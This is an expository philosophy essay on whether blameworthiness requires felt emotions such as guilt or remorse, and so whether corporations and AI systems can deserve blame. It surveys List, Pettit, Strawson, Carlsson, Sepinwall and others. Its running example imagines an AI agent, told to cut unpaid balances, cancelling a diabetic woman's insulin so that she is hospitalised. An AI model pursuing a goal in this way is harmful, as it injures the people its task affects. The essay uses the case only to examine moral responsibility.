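# Does moral responsibility require emotions that corporations and AI systems lack?

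## The question, the terms and the basic argument

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a corporation, as distinct from the people who work in it, can deserve blame. Some argue that it cannot, because only a being capable of certain emotions, usually guilt, can deserve blame, and a corporation has no emotions. Their opponents reply that a corporation can have something that serves the same function as guilt, or that deserving blame does not require emotion. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI systems take harmful actions that no person chose for them, and may well feel nothing about it.

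Suppose a woman with diabetes gets her insulin from a mail-order pharmacy. She has fallen behind with her payments and has written to say that she has almost no insulin left. In one case, a three-person accounts committee applies the company's standing rule on late payers, the deliveries stop, and she ends up in hospital. In a second case, the company has handed its accounts to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and has told it to reduce unpaid balances. The program processes her letter and cancels the deliveries, and she ends up in hospital with the same injury. If a single clerk had read the letter and cancelled the insulin anyway, most people would think the clerk deserved blame. Does the company deserve blame when its normal procedure has the same result, and does the AI agent deserve blame in the second case?

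"Responsible" can mean three things in such cases. Causal responsibility means only that something brought the harm about. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a hurricane, which can cause huge damage without being responsible in any further sense. Legal responsibility is liability that the law imposes. Under strict liability, which List thinks may suit AI systems that cannot answer for themselves, an owner or operator pays for the harm even if nobody was negligent. Moral responsibility, in this debate, means blameworthiness, or deserving blame for a wrong.

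The case of the oil company BP shows how much legal and moral responsibility can differ. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and began a spill of nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and lying, and its criminal and civil payments came to more than $42 billion. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, the philosopher David Shoemaker (2019) distinguishes this legal responsibility from the responsibility to which people hold one another. He lived in New Orleans at the time and remembers people who could not find a target for their anger. Protesters boycotted BP filling stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott hurt small independent owners. The courts settled what BP had to pay, but not whether BP itself, rather than some of its managers, was a fitting object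 of that anger.

### How a company can hold a view of its own

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a problem in group decision-making that makes it hard to treat "the company" as only shorthand for the people in it. If it is only shorthand, the pharmacy case is easy, because we need only find the guilty employee or admit that there is none.

Their example is an employee-owned company. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Each will favour the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. They vote as follows.

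| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent, since each rejects one condition and therefore rejects the sacrifice. The majority is inconsistent, because it accepts all three conditions but rejects the sacrifice that follows from them. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. If the group goes by the votes in the last column, it keeps the pay rise but can't give a coherent reason for doing so. It could go by the votes on the three conditions instead, but then it would buy the guard even though every employee is against it. The same thing can happen in a court with three judges. Two may find that there was a valid contract, and two that the defendant's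 conduct breached it, while only one believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments for every combination of rational individual views if it settles each proposition by the members' votes on that proposition alone, applies the same rule to every proposition and counts all members equally. To be coherent, a group must sometimes overrule its members on a proposition.

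Most organisations have reason to keep their decisions consistent, because they remain committed to earlier ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it considers the rest of the budget in September, those votes limit the positions it can consistently take, whatever its members now prefer. In Shoemaker's summary, Pettit concludes that groups with a mission and a public record come under strong pressure to let past judgments and agreed premises determine their conclusions.

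The voting table alone does not establish that a company has a mind, because an average can also match nobody. No family has 2.4 children. The group's verdict has more standing than an average because the organisation then treats it as settled, reasons from it to the next decision and acts on it. This fits List's definition of an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A corporate agent, then, is an organisation whose procedures give it beliefs and aims that need not match those of any member.

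The pharmacy could be such an agent. Suppose its rule stops deliveries when an account is sixty days overdue, the customer has had a proper warning, and she can get the medicine elsewhere. Each committee member doubts a different condition and so would have kept the insulin coming, but a majority accepts each condition, so deliveries stop. Individuals may still bear some blame. List holds members responsible to the extent that they knowingly carried out the group's act, authorised it or designed the organisation, which may include whoever wrote the rule. But he argues that their shares of responsibility need not add up to what a single person would have deserved for the same act. Shoemaker reports that Michael McKenna doubts that collectives are really agents, and doubts still more that they could be morally responsible ones.

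The core of an AI agent is usually a language model, a large mathematical function that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and hold conversations. To make an agent, they connect the model to software that acts on its output. Given a goal, the model produces a command, such as a database search or an email. The software executes the command and returns the result to the model as more text, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. List thinks that AI systems and corporations both meet his definition of an intentional agent, and suggests that a corporation is a kind of AI system running on social rather than electronic hardware. He also notes that people make up a corporation, whereas they typically only design and operate an AI system. Even a corporation that has no emotions of its own therefore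 has members who do.

### Guilt, remorse, shame and sympathy

Guilt is a painful response to one's own wrongdoing that moves a person to admit it and repair it. Remorse is also pain at one's own wrong, but it centres on the person wronged. Shoemaker describes it as repeatedly going over the damage from the victim's point of view, and illustrates this with the questionnaire item "I know how you feel now." He also uses the word for hurts that wrong nobody, such as a forgotten birthday. Shame concerns the self. The ashamed person has fallen short of an ideal and wants to hide, so may not repair anything.

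Sympathy means being moved by how another person fares, and includes the ability to appreciate what a victim feels. People can feel it without having done anything wrong, as they do for the victims of earthquakes. Shoemaker writes instead of empathy, by which he means taking up another's perspective and feeling things from there, and he makes it the main ingredient of remorse. The distinctions between these terms are not sharp. Shoemaker allows that someone might count the brooding as part of guilt, and says that his argument would still hold.

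Each of the four words also has a felt and a functional sense. A phenomenal state is one that is felt, meaning there is something it is like to be in it. A functional state is defined by its causes and effects, whether or not anyone feels it. Hunger is both a gnawing sensation and a state that lack of food produces and that sends an animal looking for a meal. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger when the battery runs low has a crude version of the functional state but presumably no sensation.

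In the felt sense, guilt is the pang. Functional guilt is a state that does the work of guilt (recognising one's wrong, attending to it, admitting it, repairing it), felt or not. The other three divide in the same way:

- Felt remorse is pain at what the victim went through. Its functional counterpart would be a process that keeps returning to the victim's loss and gives it weight in later decisions.
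- Felt shame is the misery of exposure, and functional shame a tendency to withdraw or conceal after failing to meet a standard.
- Felt sympathy is being pained or gladdened by another's fortunes. Functional sympathy is a steady disposition to let those fortunes change what one does.

If the pharmacy responded to the woman's injury with an inquiry, a public admission, compensation and a new rule, it could reasonably be said to have functional guilt. Its managers' private distress would not show that the company felt anything. Björnsson and Hess (2017) observe in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* that individuals can be ashamed of or indignant about what their corporation has done, but that the debate is about whether the corporation itself has such attitudes.

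### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the basic argument against corporate blameworthiness is short:

1. An agent can be blameworthy only if it is capable of guilt.
2. Guilt is a felt state, so an agent that feels nothing is not capable of guilt.
3. Corporations feel nothing.
4. Therefore, corporations are not blameworthy.

Replacing "corporations" with "AI systems" in the last two lines gives the argument against AI blameworthiness. Replacing "guilt" with "remorse" or "sympathy" gives other versions, which may be stronger or weaker. Premise 1, the emotion requirement, owes much to P. F. Strawson. He explained responsibility through what he called the reactive attitudes, the emotions by which people hold each other responsible, such as resentment, indignation and guilt. Amy Sepinwall, of the Wharton School, defends the conclusion about corporations.

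Philosophers disagree about whether emotions are required for moral agency itself or only for blameworthiness. For Sepinwall, a corporation that cannot feel guilt might still be a moral agent, able to act rightly or wrongly, but it would not be an appropriate target of blame. Björnsson and Hess, as LeBar (2019) reports their view, hold that a fully fledged moral agent must be able to act freely, respond to moral considerations and have reactive attitudes, particularly guilt and indignation. On their view, a corporation that cannot feel guilt would be less than a full moral agent.

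The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning between steps. List proposes that, to be fit to be held responsible, an agent needs to be able to make normative judgments and respond to them, to have the information to assess its options, and to have control over which option it takes. Premise 1 is false on this account because emotion is not among the conditions. Premise 1 also fails if blame is fundamentally a form of protest, as several philosophers maintain, because one can protest against an agent that cannot feel the force of the protest.

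Björnsson and Hess argue that a corporation can have a moral equivalent of guilt. They reason that the pain of guilt matters only for what it leads people to notice and do. If they are right, premise 2 may be true of guilt in the strict sense, but premise 1 is too strong, because this functional equivalent is enough for moral responsibility.

Shoemaker accepts that corporations can have functional guilt and rebuilds the argument around remorse, which he thinks has no functional equivalent in corporations as they now are. But he does not accept the conclusion as it stands either, because he thinks "blameworthy" covers more than one thing. A corporation can be answerable for its decisions, and so open to disapproval and protest, without being accountable in the way that makes anger fitting. He therefore thinks line 4 holds for angry blame but not for blame that consists of disapproval and protest.

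Most parties to the dispute accept premise 3 for corporations, though a few philosophers hold that an organisation can feel through the people who make it up. An AI agent is not made up of people, so this reply does not apply to it. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system could feel anything in its own right. List calls the prospect of conscious AI very hypothetical. Someone less sure than List who accepts premises 1 and 2 can conclude only that an AI system is not blameworthy if it feels nothing.

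## Why blameworthiness might require guilt, remorse or sympathy

Philosophers have defended the emotion requirement in three main ways. Some argue that blame is a message to the wrongdoer, and that an agent incapable of guilt could not respond to it properly. Others argue that an agent without moral emotions cannot grasp why a wrong is wrong, and so does not deserve blame for doing it. A third group holds that being blameworthy simply means deserving to feel guilty. These arguments from communication, understanding and desert can succeed or fail independently. They call for different emotions, and only the argument from desert clearly requires that the agent be able to feel them.

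### Strawson on resentment

All three arguments draw on *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson's (1962) lecture about free will. Philosophers disagreed about whether anyone could deserve blame if earlier causes settle everything that people do, and Strawson answered that both sides had neglected how people actually react to one another. Treading on someone's hand by accident can hurt them just as much as doing it out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson thought resentment was a response to the other person's attitude and reflected a demand for some degree of good will or regard. In his view, indignation reflects the same demand on behalf of others, and guilt reflects it when people apply it to themselves.

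Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" suggest that the injury did not come from ill will, but others could still properly resent him for something else. "He's only a child" and "He suffers from delusions" make any resentment of him inappropriate, at least for now. People then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may fight him, or even negotiate with him, but they cannot really quarrel with him.

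Strawson extends this to anyone impervious to guilt and similar feelings about his own conduct, whom he describes as "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense". This is the emotion requirement in outline, but Strawson gives little argument for it in the lecture. He observes that resentment tends to fade when people see someone in this light, but it might fade because it is useless rather than because it is undeserved. He notes that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards perfectly normal adults, as a refuge from the strain of dealing with them. He also avoids claiming that a readiness to accept punishment as one's due always comes with "remorseful pangs", so he leaves open whether guilt has to be felt.

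### The argument from communication

Later philosophers filled the gap by treating resentment as a way of addressing someone. Gary Watson, Stephen Darwall and Shoemaker have each given a version of this argument, and Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out the reasoning they share:

1. A morally responsible agent is one that others can sensibly blame.
2. Blame consists of resentment or indignation, and these are messages addressed to the wrongdoer.
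3. Others can sensibly address a message to an agent only if the agent is able to give it uptake.
4. Uptake of blame means sincerely acknowledging one's fault, which involves feeling guilt.
5. Therefore, a morally responsible agent must be capable of guilt.

Blame is addressed to one recipient. Macnamara compares it with a parent's demand that the children clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, the children have not done what the parent asked. A victim likewise wants something from the wrongdoer in particular that a cheque from the wrongdoer's insurer will not provide. Uptake is the blamed agent's recognition of blame as a moral demand, and its response to that demand. Premise 3 rests on the idea that nobody can fill a role without the abilities that define it, just as someone who cannot make a promise cannot be a groom.

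McKenna turns this idea into a three-stage model of blame as a conversation, which Paul Russell (2017) describes in a review of McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility*. A clerk who reads the diabetic woman's letter and cancels her insulin anyway makes what McKenna calls a moral contribution, because his act, like a remark, has a meaning, in this case that she matters little to him. Her family engage in moral address when they confront him in anger. He can then give a moral account of himself, perhaps by explaining what he did or offering an excuse. McKenna thinks that a competent moral agent must know how others will take his acts, just as a competent speaker must know how listeners will take her words. An agent that is incapable of even one stage cannot take part in the exchange.

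The emotion at issue is guilt, although Shoemaker also mentions remorse. Shoemaker thinks that a person who blames a wrongdoer invites the wrongdoer to feel what she feels, which takes empathy. On this view, blameworthiness requires only the capacity to feel guilt, so an embezzler who can feel guilty but laughs at the people he has ruined is not a counterexample.

It is less clear that the guilt has to be painful. Darwall, whom Macnamara quotes, says that resentment seeks to have the wrongdoer acknowledge that he has wronged someone and take responsibility, for example by paying compensation. An agent might do all this without feeling any pain. Macnamara notes that a critic could say blame seeks some less demanding kind of uptake, but leaves the objection unanswered because nobody had yet published it. Functional guilt is a natural candidate for such uptake.

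A different problem is that people blame those who will never answer, as when they nurse private grudges or blame the dead. T. M. Scanlon objects that blame is not communication, even in an incipient form. Telling someone off is communication, and it may be pointless if he cannot see its force, but Scanlon thinks this does not make the blame itself inappropriate. Macnamara replies that "communication" can mean a message as well as the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is in its owner's garage. Unspoken resentment is a message in the same sense, because it represents the other person as having done wrong and is directed at getting him to acknowledge it.

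This reply works better for private grudges than for the dead. Someone could still put up the sign, but a daughter's resentment of her dead father will never reach him. Defenders of the argument can say that blame depends on what he was like when he acted, and that he could have felt guilty then. Macnamara points out that blame can misfire for many reasons unrelated to the wrongdoer's competence. But if it can be right to blame someone who is no longer able to answer, an inability to answer is not enough to rule blame out. Defenders need some other reason why the capacity for guilt mattered at the time of the act.

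Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert deny that blame always seeks a response from the wrongdoer. Talbert thinks that someone who denounces a committed racist may be affirming her own moral standing, whatever he thinks of it. Carlsson, in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, answers that people can have reason to protest in this way against someone who is not blameworthy, so a reason to protest does not show that its target is blameworthy. Russell separately objects to McKenna's model by distinguishing whether resentment is justified from whether it is right to express it in a certain way, since justified resentment can be expressed in a form that ruins any dialogue. If he is right, the futility of a conversation may be a reason to keep quiet, but it does not show that the wrongdoer is blameless.

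McKenna also argues that an agent unable to understand resentment would not have understood what it was doing when it acted. This argument does not depend on whether anyone will answer.

### The argument from understanding

This argument concerns what the agent could grasp before it acted:

1. An agent is blameworthy for a wrong only if it was able to grasp the moral reasons against it.
2. An agent can grasp those reasons only if it is capable of moral emotions.
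3. Therefore, an agent is blameworthy only if it is capable of moral emotions.

Premise 1 explains why people do not hold small children fully responsible. Premise 2 is a form of sentimentalism, the view that moral understanding rests on emotion. Russell defends a version he calls the condition of moral sense. He argues that responsible agents must themselves be able to hold people responsible, and that this ability involves being susceptible to the reactive attitudes.

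McKenna adopts Russell's condition and combines it with Darwall's idea of a second-personal reason, a reason one person gives another by making a demand she has the authority to make. The letter in the pharmacy case contains two reasons to keep sending insulin. The woman will fall ill without it, and she is asking the company not to do this to her, which she is entitled to ask. An agent with no moral sense might work out that customers resent such treatment and sometimes sue, and take this into account. But McKenna claims that it could not regard her entitlement to make the demand as what makes the demand binding.

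Blameworthiness might require emotions besides guilt. According to Shoemaker, McKenna holds that only an agent that can resent others is a fitting target of resentment. Strawson thought that resentment, indignation and guilt have common roots in human nature. He doubted that we could even conceive of a "moral solipsist", someone who resents wrongs to himself but never feels indignant for anyone else. Sympathy plausibly has a separate role in making the woman's illness count as a reason to send the insulin and not just as medical information.

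Whether the agent must feel these emotions depends on what they contribute. If they only alert the agent to reasons it would otherwise overlook, an unfelt state that did this as reliably would work as well. But a sentimentalist could make the stronger claim that feeling how serious a wrong is forms part of understanding it. Macnamara describes guilt as a way of emotionally appreciating the force and significance of what one has done. An agent that felt nothing might know that an act was wrong and still lack this appreciation.

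Again, the capacity matters rather than its exercise, because the clerk need not have felt anything as he read the letter. But the capacity can come in degrees. Strawson describes children as growing gradually into responsibility, so that parents have to keep shifting between training them and really resenting what they do. An agent with a weak moral sense may therefore be partly blameworthy. McKenna's version is also limited, because the demands he thinks an agent without moral sense would miss are only one class of moral reasons, though an important one. Such an agent might still see other moral reasons and be responsible to some extent.

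One objection to premise 2 is that people can know about things they can't sense directly. A colour-blind driver can tell when a traffic light is red because red is at the top. An agent without guilt could similarly learn from other people what they resent and why. The sentimentalist can reply that this knowledge is second-hand and that the agent will make mistakes in unfamiliar cases, as the driver will at an unusual set of lights. Björnsson and Hess leave room for an agent that learns from others in this way, because they tie moral agency to these emotions only in "non-parasitic cases". How well anyone manages without such emotions is partly a psychological question, and psychopathy is the usual test case.

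Scanlon's theory of blame is a more serious threat because it challenges premise 1. He explains blame as a change in a relationship, not as an emotion. Suppose Anna tells a mutual friend a secret that Ben asked her to keep. Ben stops confiding in her, no longer counts on her loyalty and feels less inclined to do her favours. On Scanlon's account, Ben blames Anna if he changes his attitude towards her in these ways because of the attitude she has shown towards him. He may also be angry, but need not be. It also does not seem to matter whether Anna can see what was wrong with what she did, because her indifference damages the friendship either way.

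In reply, Carlsson grants that Scanlon has captured part of what people call blame. But he borrows a point from Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, that such sceptics can agree that a betrayal damages a friendship while denying that anyone deserves to suffer for what they have done. Scanlon's theory therefore doesn't settle whether wrongdoers deserve a response that hurts, which is the question that divides sceptics from everyone else.

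This reply does not support premise 1 for every kind of blame. If withdrawing trust is a form of blame, an agent without moral emotions can be an appropriate target of it. The emotion requirement is more plausible for resentment, which is hostile and which people commonly think must be deserved.

### The argument from desert

The third way to defend the emotion requirement starts from what wrongdoers deserve. As McKenna (2019) explains in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, philosophers usually mean that a person deserves blame just because of how she acted, for instance because she freely did something she knew to be wrong, and not because blaming her would be useful. Carlsson proposes that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. He reaches this view by rejecting two others.

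Peter Graham and Pamela Hieronymi identify blame with an emotion, such as resentment, whether or not anyone expresses it. Graham compares it with fear, which is appropriate when its object is dangerous, as a tiger is. Resentment is likewise appropriate when the person did show ill will or disrespect. Carlsson objects that this does not justify expressing the resentment, which can hurt the person. His example is Phineas Gage, whose character changed for the worse after an iron bar went through the front of his brain. If Gage then made an intentionally cruel joke, he would have shown ill will, but he could fairly complain if someone berated him for it.

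Carlsson argues that blameworthy people deserve the pain of recognising what they have done, not just other people's expressions of resentment. He imagines two men, John and Paul, who commit equally serious crimes with no excuse. John cares what others think and is prone to guilt, so their anger leaves him badly shaken. Paul is unmoved by it. A bully might even take pride in his victim's protests if they impress his friends. Carlsson concludes that equally blameworthy people deserve the same pain, not just the same scolding, and that guilt always includes this pain.

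Not everyone will agree that equal blameworthiness calls for equal suffering. But if Carlsson is right, his proposal can serve as the first premise of an argument for the emotion requirement:

1. To be blameworthy for a wrong is to deserve to feel guilt for it.
2. To feel guilt is to suffer.
3. An agent can deserve to feel guilt only if it is capable of feeling it.
4. Therefore, an agent is blameworthy only if it is capable of felt guilt.

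Carlsson argues for premise 1 and thinks premise 2 needs no defence. His own aim in using them is to show that people are blameworthy only for what they can control. Premise 3 is an addition, and someone might object that people can deserve what they cannot have. A bankrupt swindler, for example, may deserve a fine he cannot pay. But Carlsson also holds that when someone deserves to feel guilty, it would be good in itself if he did, and others have some reason to bring it about. It is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to produce guilt in an agent that could never feel it, so premise 3 is plausible on Carlsson's understanding of desert.

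This argument depends on felt guilt, and functional guilt would not satisfy it. The argument does not require that the wrongdoer actually feel guilty, since Paul seldom does and is as blameworthy as John. In *Deserving to Suffer*, Portmore argues that the feeling matters because culpable wrongdoers owe it to their victims to hold themselves accountable, to show proper regard for them and to appreciate the moral significance of what they did, and that they cannot do all this without feeling guilt. A defender of functional guilt would have to show that an agent can do these things without any unpleasant experience.

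Randolph Clarke, whose work inspired Carlsson's, agrees that blameworthy people deserve to feel guilty, but thinks they deserve it because they are blameworthy. This order is surely more natural, since most people would say that an embezzler deserves to feel guilty because the theft was his fault. Clarke also thinks that feeling guilty includes the thought that one is blameworthy. If he is right, Carlsson's definition is circular, because it uses guilt to explain blameworthiness, and guilt already includes the idea of blameworthiness.

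Carlsson avoids the circle by giving guilt a simpler content. A person who feels guilty is pained by the thought that he acted with ill will, and whether he deserves this pain is a separate moral question. The drawback is that someone could feel guilty, be right about what he did and intended, and still not deserve the feeling. Carlsson accepts this, and points out that people sometimes tell a friend that he did it but should not feel bad about it.

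The order of explanation affects the emotion requirement. If being blameworthy is just deserving guilt, an agent that cannot deserve guilt cannot be blameworthy. On Clarke's view, someone who already had good grounds for calling the pharmacy company blameworthy could instead conclude that some blameworthy agents do not deserve guilt because they cannot feel it. Carlsson raises the same difficulty for Clarke about control, since those who think people can be blameworthy for what they do not control could deny that the blameworthy always deserve to feel guilty.

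Carlsson's view may also not cover all blame. According to *Blame, Deserved Guilt, and Harms to Standing*, he defends it for accountability blame, which involves resentment, indignation and guilt, but not for what he calls attributability blame. He also admits that there could be a rival notion of blameworthiness, on which guilt need only be fitting, not deserved. Embarrassment can be fitting without being deserved, for example when a man makes a racist remark after somebody spikes his drink, and perhaps guilt can too. Carlsson prefers his own notion, partly because other people have a reason to make a wrongdoer feel guilty if he deserves it, whereas nobody has a reason to embarrass a person just because embarrassment would be fitting.

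The dead also pose a problem for the argument from desert. A slave trader who died unrepentant seems as blameworthy now as when he was alive, but he can no longer feel guilt. Premise 3 therefore has to concern whether an agent was ever capable of guilt, not whether it is now. Fazeli (2026) argues in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* that people become less blameworthy as they receive the moral harm they deserve, and that this can happen long after they have died. The harm the dead receive cannot be the pain of guilt, so if Fazeli is right that they deserve it, deserving blame cannot consist only in deserving to feel guilty.

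## The argument that corporations cannot feel and so cannot be blamed

Amy Sepinwall defends the basic argument against corporate blameworthiness by starting from what blame is for. She sketched the argument in a short essay, *The Unemotional Corporation* (2014), and developed it in a later chapter called "Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation". Her reasoning has five steps:

1. Part of the aim of blame is to make its target feel guilty.
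2. It therefore makes sense to blame only something that can feel guilty.
3. Guilt involves feelings.
4. Corporations have no feelings.
5. Therefore, it makes no sense to blame corporations, and they are not blameworthy.

Step 1 goes further than most versions of the argument from communication, because the acknowledgement that Darwall describes might come without any pain. Sepinwall suggests that a significant part of the purpose of blame may be to cause the sinking stomach and inward cringe of someone under reproach. Suppose the pharmacy clerk calmly agreed with the diabetic woman's family that he had wronged her, and offered to pay her hospital bill. He would have given the acknowledgement Darwall describes, but the family's blame would not yet have caused the pain Sepinwall has in mind.

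This makes step 3 easy to defend, because a sinking feeling has to be felt and functional guilt would not be enough. But it also makes the argument depend heavily on her description of blame. Someone who thinks that blame aims only at admission and repair will reject step 1, and the rest of the argument gives no reason to think that the blamed party must feel anything.

Sepinwall treats step 4 as close to obvious. She writes that, in everyday terms, the corporation lacks a heart. Matthew Baddorf also starts from the claim that collectives feel nothing, but he argues further that only something conscious can have a mind, so a company could not even have the beliefs and aims that List and Pettit attribute to it. Sepinwall doesn't need this stronger claim, because she allows that a corporation might be a moral agent.

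Steps 2 and 5 are more doubtful. In a Knowledge at Wharton radio discussion, *Wharton's Eric Orts and Amy Sepinwall discuss 'The Moral Responsibility of Firms'*, Sepinwall says only that blame is "in part" an attempt to produce guilt. It may have other aims that can be met when the target is a corporation. In a Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she says that the criminal law also gives victims and the community a chance to unleash their indignation. She thinks a corporation is an unsuitable target for this too, because it cannot acknowledge or absorb their anger. But the protester in Talbert's example does not need the racist she denounces to absorb her anger.

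Scanlon's and Russell's objections to the argument from communication suggest that a company might deserve blame even if blaming it were pointless. Sepinwall could respond by adding the argument from desert, but she would then also have to answer Clarke's objection to it.

Sepinwall's 2014 essay contains a second argument, which belongs with the argument from understanding. She writes that to tell right from wrong, an agent must be able to imagine being on the receiving end of an act, and that this takes memories of similar experiences. The pharmacy company has never been ill or frightened. An obvious reply is that its employees have been, and can do the imagining for it. This reply does not apply in the same form to the argument about blame, because a company might learn from its staff that stopping the insulin was wrong and still be unable to feel guilty about stopping it.

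In four experiments, *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2015) found that participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. Participants felt angry at companies that were villains, but did not sympathize with companies that were victims. This anger is a difficulty for the view that ordinary anger presupposes a target with feelings.

According to Sepinwall, the company's name is a placeholder. People know that some individuals at Wells Fargo, for example, deserve blame for the bank's fraudulent accounts, but they don't know which ones, so they direct their anger at "Wells Fargo". The experiments are equally consistent with this explanation and with the view that anger does not need a target with feelings.

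Her own account of the BP oil spill makes the placeholder explanation harder to accept. She says that several relatively small errors caused the spill, and that punishing each person in proportion to their contribution would fall far short of the harm. Some contributors to *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*, which includes her chapter, call this shortfall a responsibility deficit. If "BP" only stands for those people, anger at BP should shrink to match their combined blame once everyone knows who they are. In the pharmacy case there may be no guilty individual to find, since all three members of the accounts committee would have continued the insulin supply.

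### Punishment without blame

Sepinwall denies that her argument gives companies a "blank check" for wrongdoing, because the state could still punish them. A court may not punish a human adult merely to discourage others; the person must first be guilty. Sepinwall thinks a corporation lacks this protection because it is not a moral person, so it would be enough to show that the punishment is likely to deter. On this view, a court could fine the pharmacy company heavily to frighten other pharmacies, and the company could not object that the fine was more than it deserved.

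She is less settled on whether this should happen under the criminal law. In 2014 she thought the law might hold corporations morally, and hence criminally, responsible even if they were not persons. In 2021 she told Corporate Crime Reporter that corporations are not fit targets for the criminal law, because it is meant to make offenders recognise their wrong in a deep, emotional sense. She added that someone who thinks the criminal law has a different purpose, such as deterrence, can still use it against corporations.

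Another reason to punish the company is to punish its senior managers indirectly. Sepinwall thinks they probably do deserve indignation, and because the corporation is their project, the state can hurt them by damaging it, for example by barring the company from public contracts. But this can also harm other people who depend on the company. If the pharmacy company lost its contract with the local hospitals, warehouse staff who had never heard of the diabetic woman might lose their jobs. In the 2014 essay, Sepinwall mentions such suffering as a possible reason to reject corporate criminal liability altogether.

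Eric Orts, her colleague at Wharton and an editor of *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*, worries that punishing companies lets the managers escape. He told Knowledge at Wharton that after the 2008 financial crisis, banks admitted wrongdoing and paid enormous penalties, but courts convicted very few people. Shareholders bore much of the cost. Orts thinks both the company and the individuals can be morally responsible, and he would not want punishing one to replace punishing the other.

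Sepinwall's most radical proposal is to blame executives directly, whether or not they were at fault. Criminal lawyers usually accept what *Faultless Guilt* (2016) calls the fault principle, that people may be punished only if they are blameworthy and are blameworthy only if they are at fault. Sepinwall argues instead for a form of criminal liability based on a person's relationship to the wrongdoer. Even if the pharmacy's chief executive had never seen the letter or helped to write the rule on late payers, she would bear blame because of her position, and unlike the company she could feel guilty.

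This would fill the responsibility deficit, but it could mean blaming executives who were not at fault. Hannah Arendt, in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agrees that people can be liable for things they have not done, but denies that they can be guilty, or properly feel guilty, for things in which they took no active part. If she is right, the chief executive might owe the woman compensation but could not deserve blame. Sepinwall says that responsibility is shared within a hierarchy, so executives should not expect to be excused because they did nothing wrong themselves. But she has to explain why being unable to feel guilt excuses the company when being faultless does not excuse the executive.

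She also thinks corporations should have less influence in politics. Voters choose lawmakers according to their vision of how the world should be, and she argues that forming such a vision takes empathy, which corporations lack. She favours tighter limits on political spending and lobbying. She would let governments consult corporations as they might consult foreign experts, but without giving corporations power over the result.

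### How McKenna's and Velasquez's denials differ from Sepinwall's

McKenna's doubts about corporations concern the emotions of the party that blames as well as the guilt of the party blamed. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, quotes a 2006 article in which McKenna claims that resentment, indignation and guilt "involve attendant emotions that have their own phenomenal peculiarities", meaning that each feels distinctive to the person who has it. Rich takes McKenna to conclude that corporations can act rationally and intentionally but are not moral agents. Björnsson and Hess also cite the article as an argument against corporate free will, so McKenna may have a second objection that does not depend on emotion.

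Suppose a wholesaler knowingly sells the pharmacy company a batch of spoiled insulin, and the company's lawyers write that the company is outraged. On McKenna's view, the company is not outraged, even if its lawyers are, so it cannot itself hold the wholesaler responsible. He also thinks that only an agent that can resent others is a fitting target of resentment, which counts against resenting the company for what it did to the diabetic woman. If a corporation could feel guilt but not resentment, McKenna's objection to blaming it would remain, but Sepinwall's would not.

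Manuel Velasquez made an older and broader denial in his 1983 article, *Why Corporations Are Not Responsible for Anything They Do*, which rejects the idea that corporations are moral agents at all. Scharding (2018), in a review of *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*, calls it the seminal argument that corporations cannot be morally responsible. Velasquez and David Rönnegard have since given six more arguments against literally attributing moral responsibility to corporations. The word "literally" suggests how his position differs from Sepinwall's. According to Rich, John Finnis similarly thinks that only individual humans are rational and that calling a company rational is a metaphor. On such a view, "the company stopped the insulin" is a convenient way of describing what the committee and the warehouse did.

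List and Pettit's voting examples are therefore a natural reply to Velasquez, but they don't address Sepinwall's argument. She can accept that the pharmacy company made its own decision and still point out that it felt nothing afterwards.

Velasquez also gives a practical reason. He fears, as Sepinwall (2015) explains in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, that people who think too highly of corporations will start to sacrifice their own interests for them, which could lead to a kind of corporate totalitarianism. This might be a good reason for care in how people talk about companies, but it does not show that companies are not moral agents. Sepinwall makes the corresponding point against two philosophers on the other side, Patricia Werhane and Edward Freeman, remarking that wishing a corporation were a moral agent will not make it one.

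### Whether a company can feel through its employees

Sepinwall and McKenna both assume that a company does not feel, even though its members do. Several philosophers question this. Suppose everyone at the pharmacy company hears what happened to the diabetic woman. One member of the accounts committee cannot sleep. A call handler who used to chat with the woman about her deliveries cries at her desk. The driver who delivered the woman's insulin had no say in the decision, but he feels sick whenever he passes her street. If nearly everyone at the company feels terrible about what it did, it may seem odd to insist that the company feels nothing.

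Margaret Gilbert has done most to develop this thought. Her basic idea is joint commitment. A person can cancel a personal commitment alone, but if two friends agree to walk to the next village together, neither can call off the walk without the other. In *Group Wrongs and Guilt Feelings* (1997), she argues that people jointly committed to a group's intention can reasonably regard the resulting act as "ours", and so can feel guilty about it even if they are morally innocent. She calls this membership guilt, and it would explain why the driver's sickness is not simply confusion about who made the decision.

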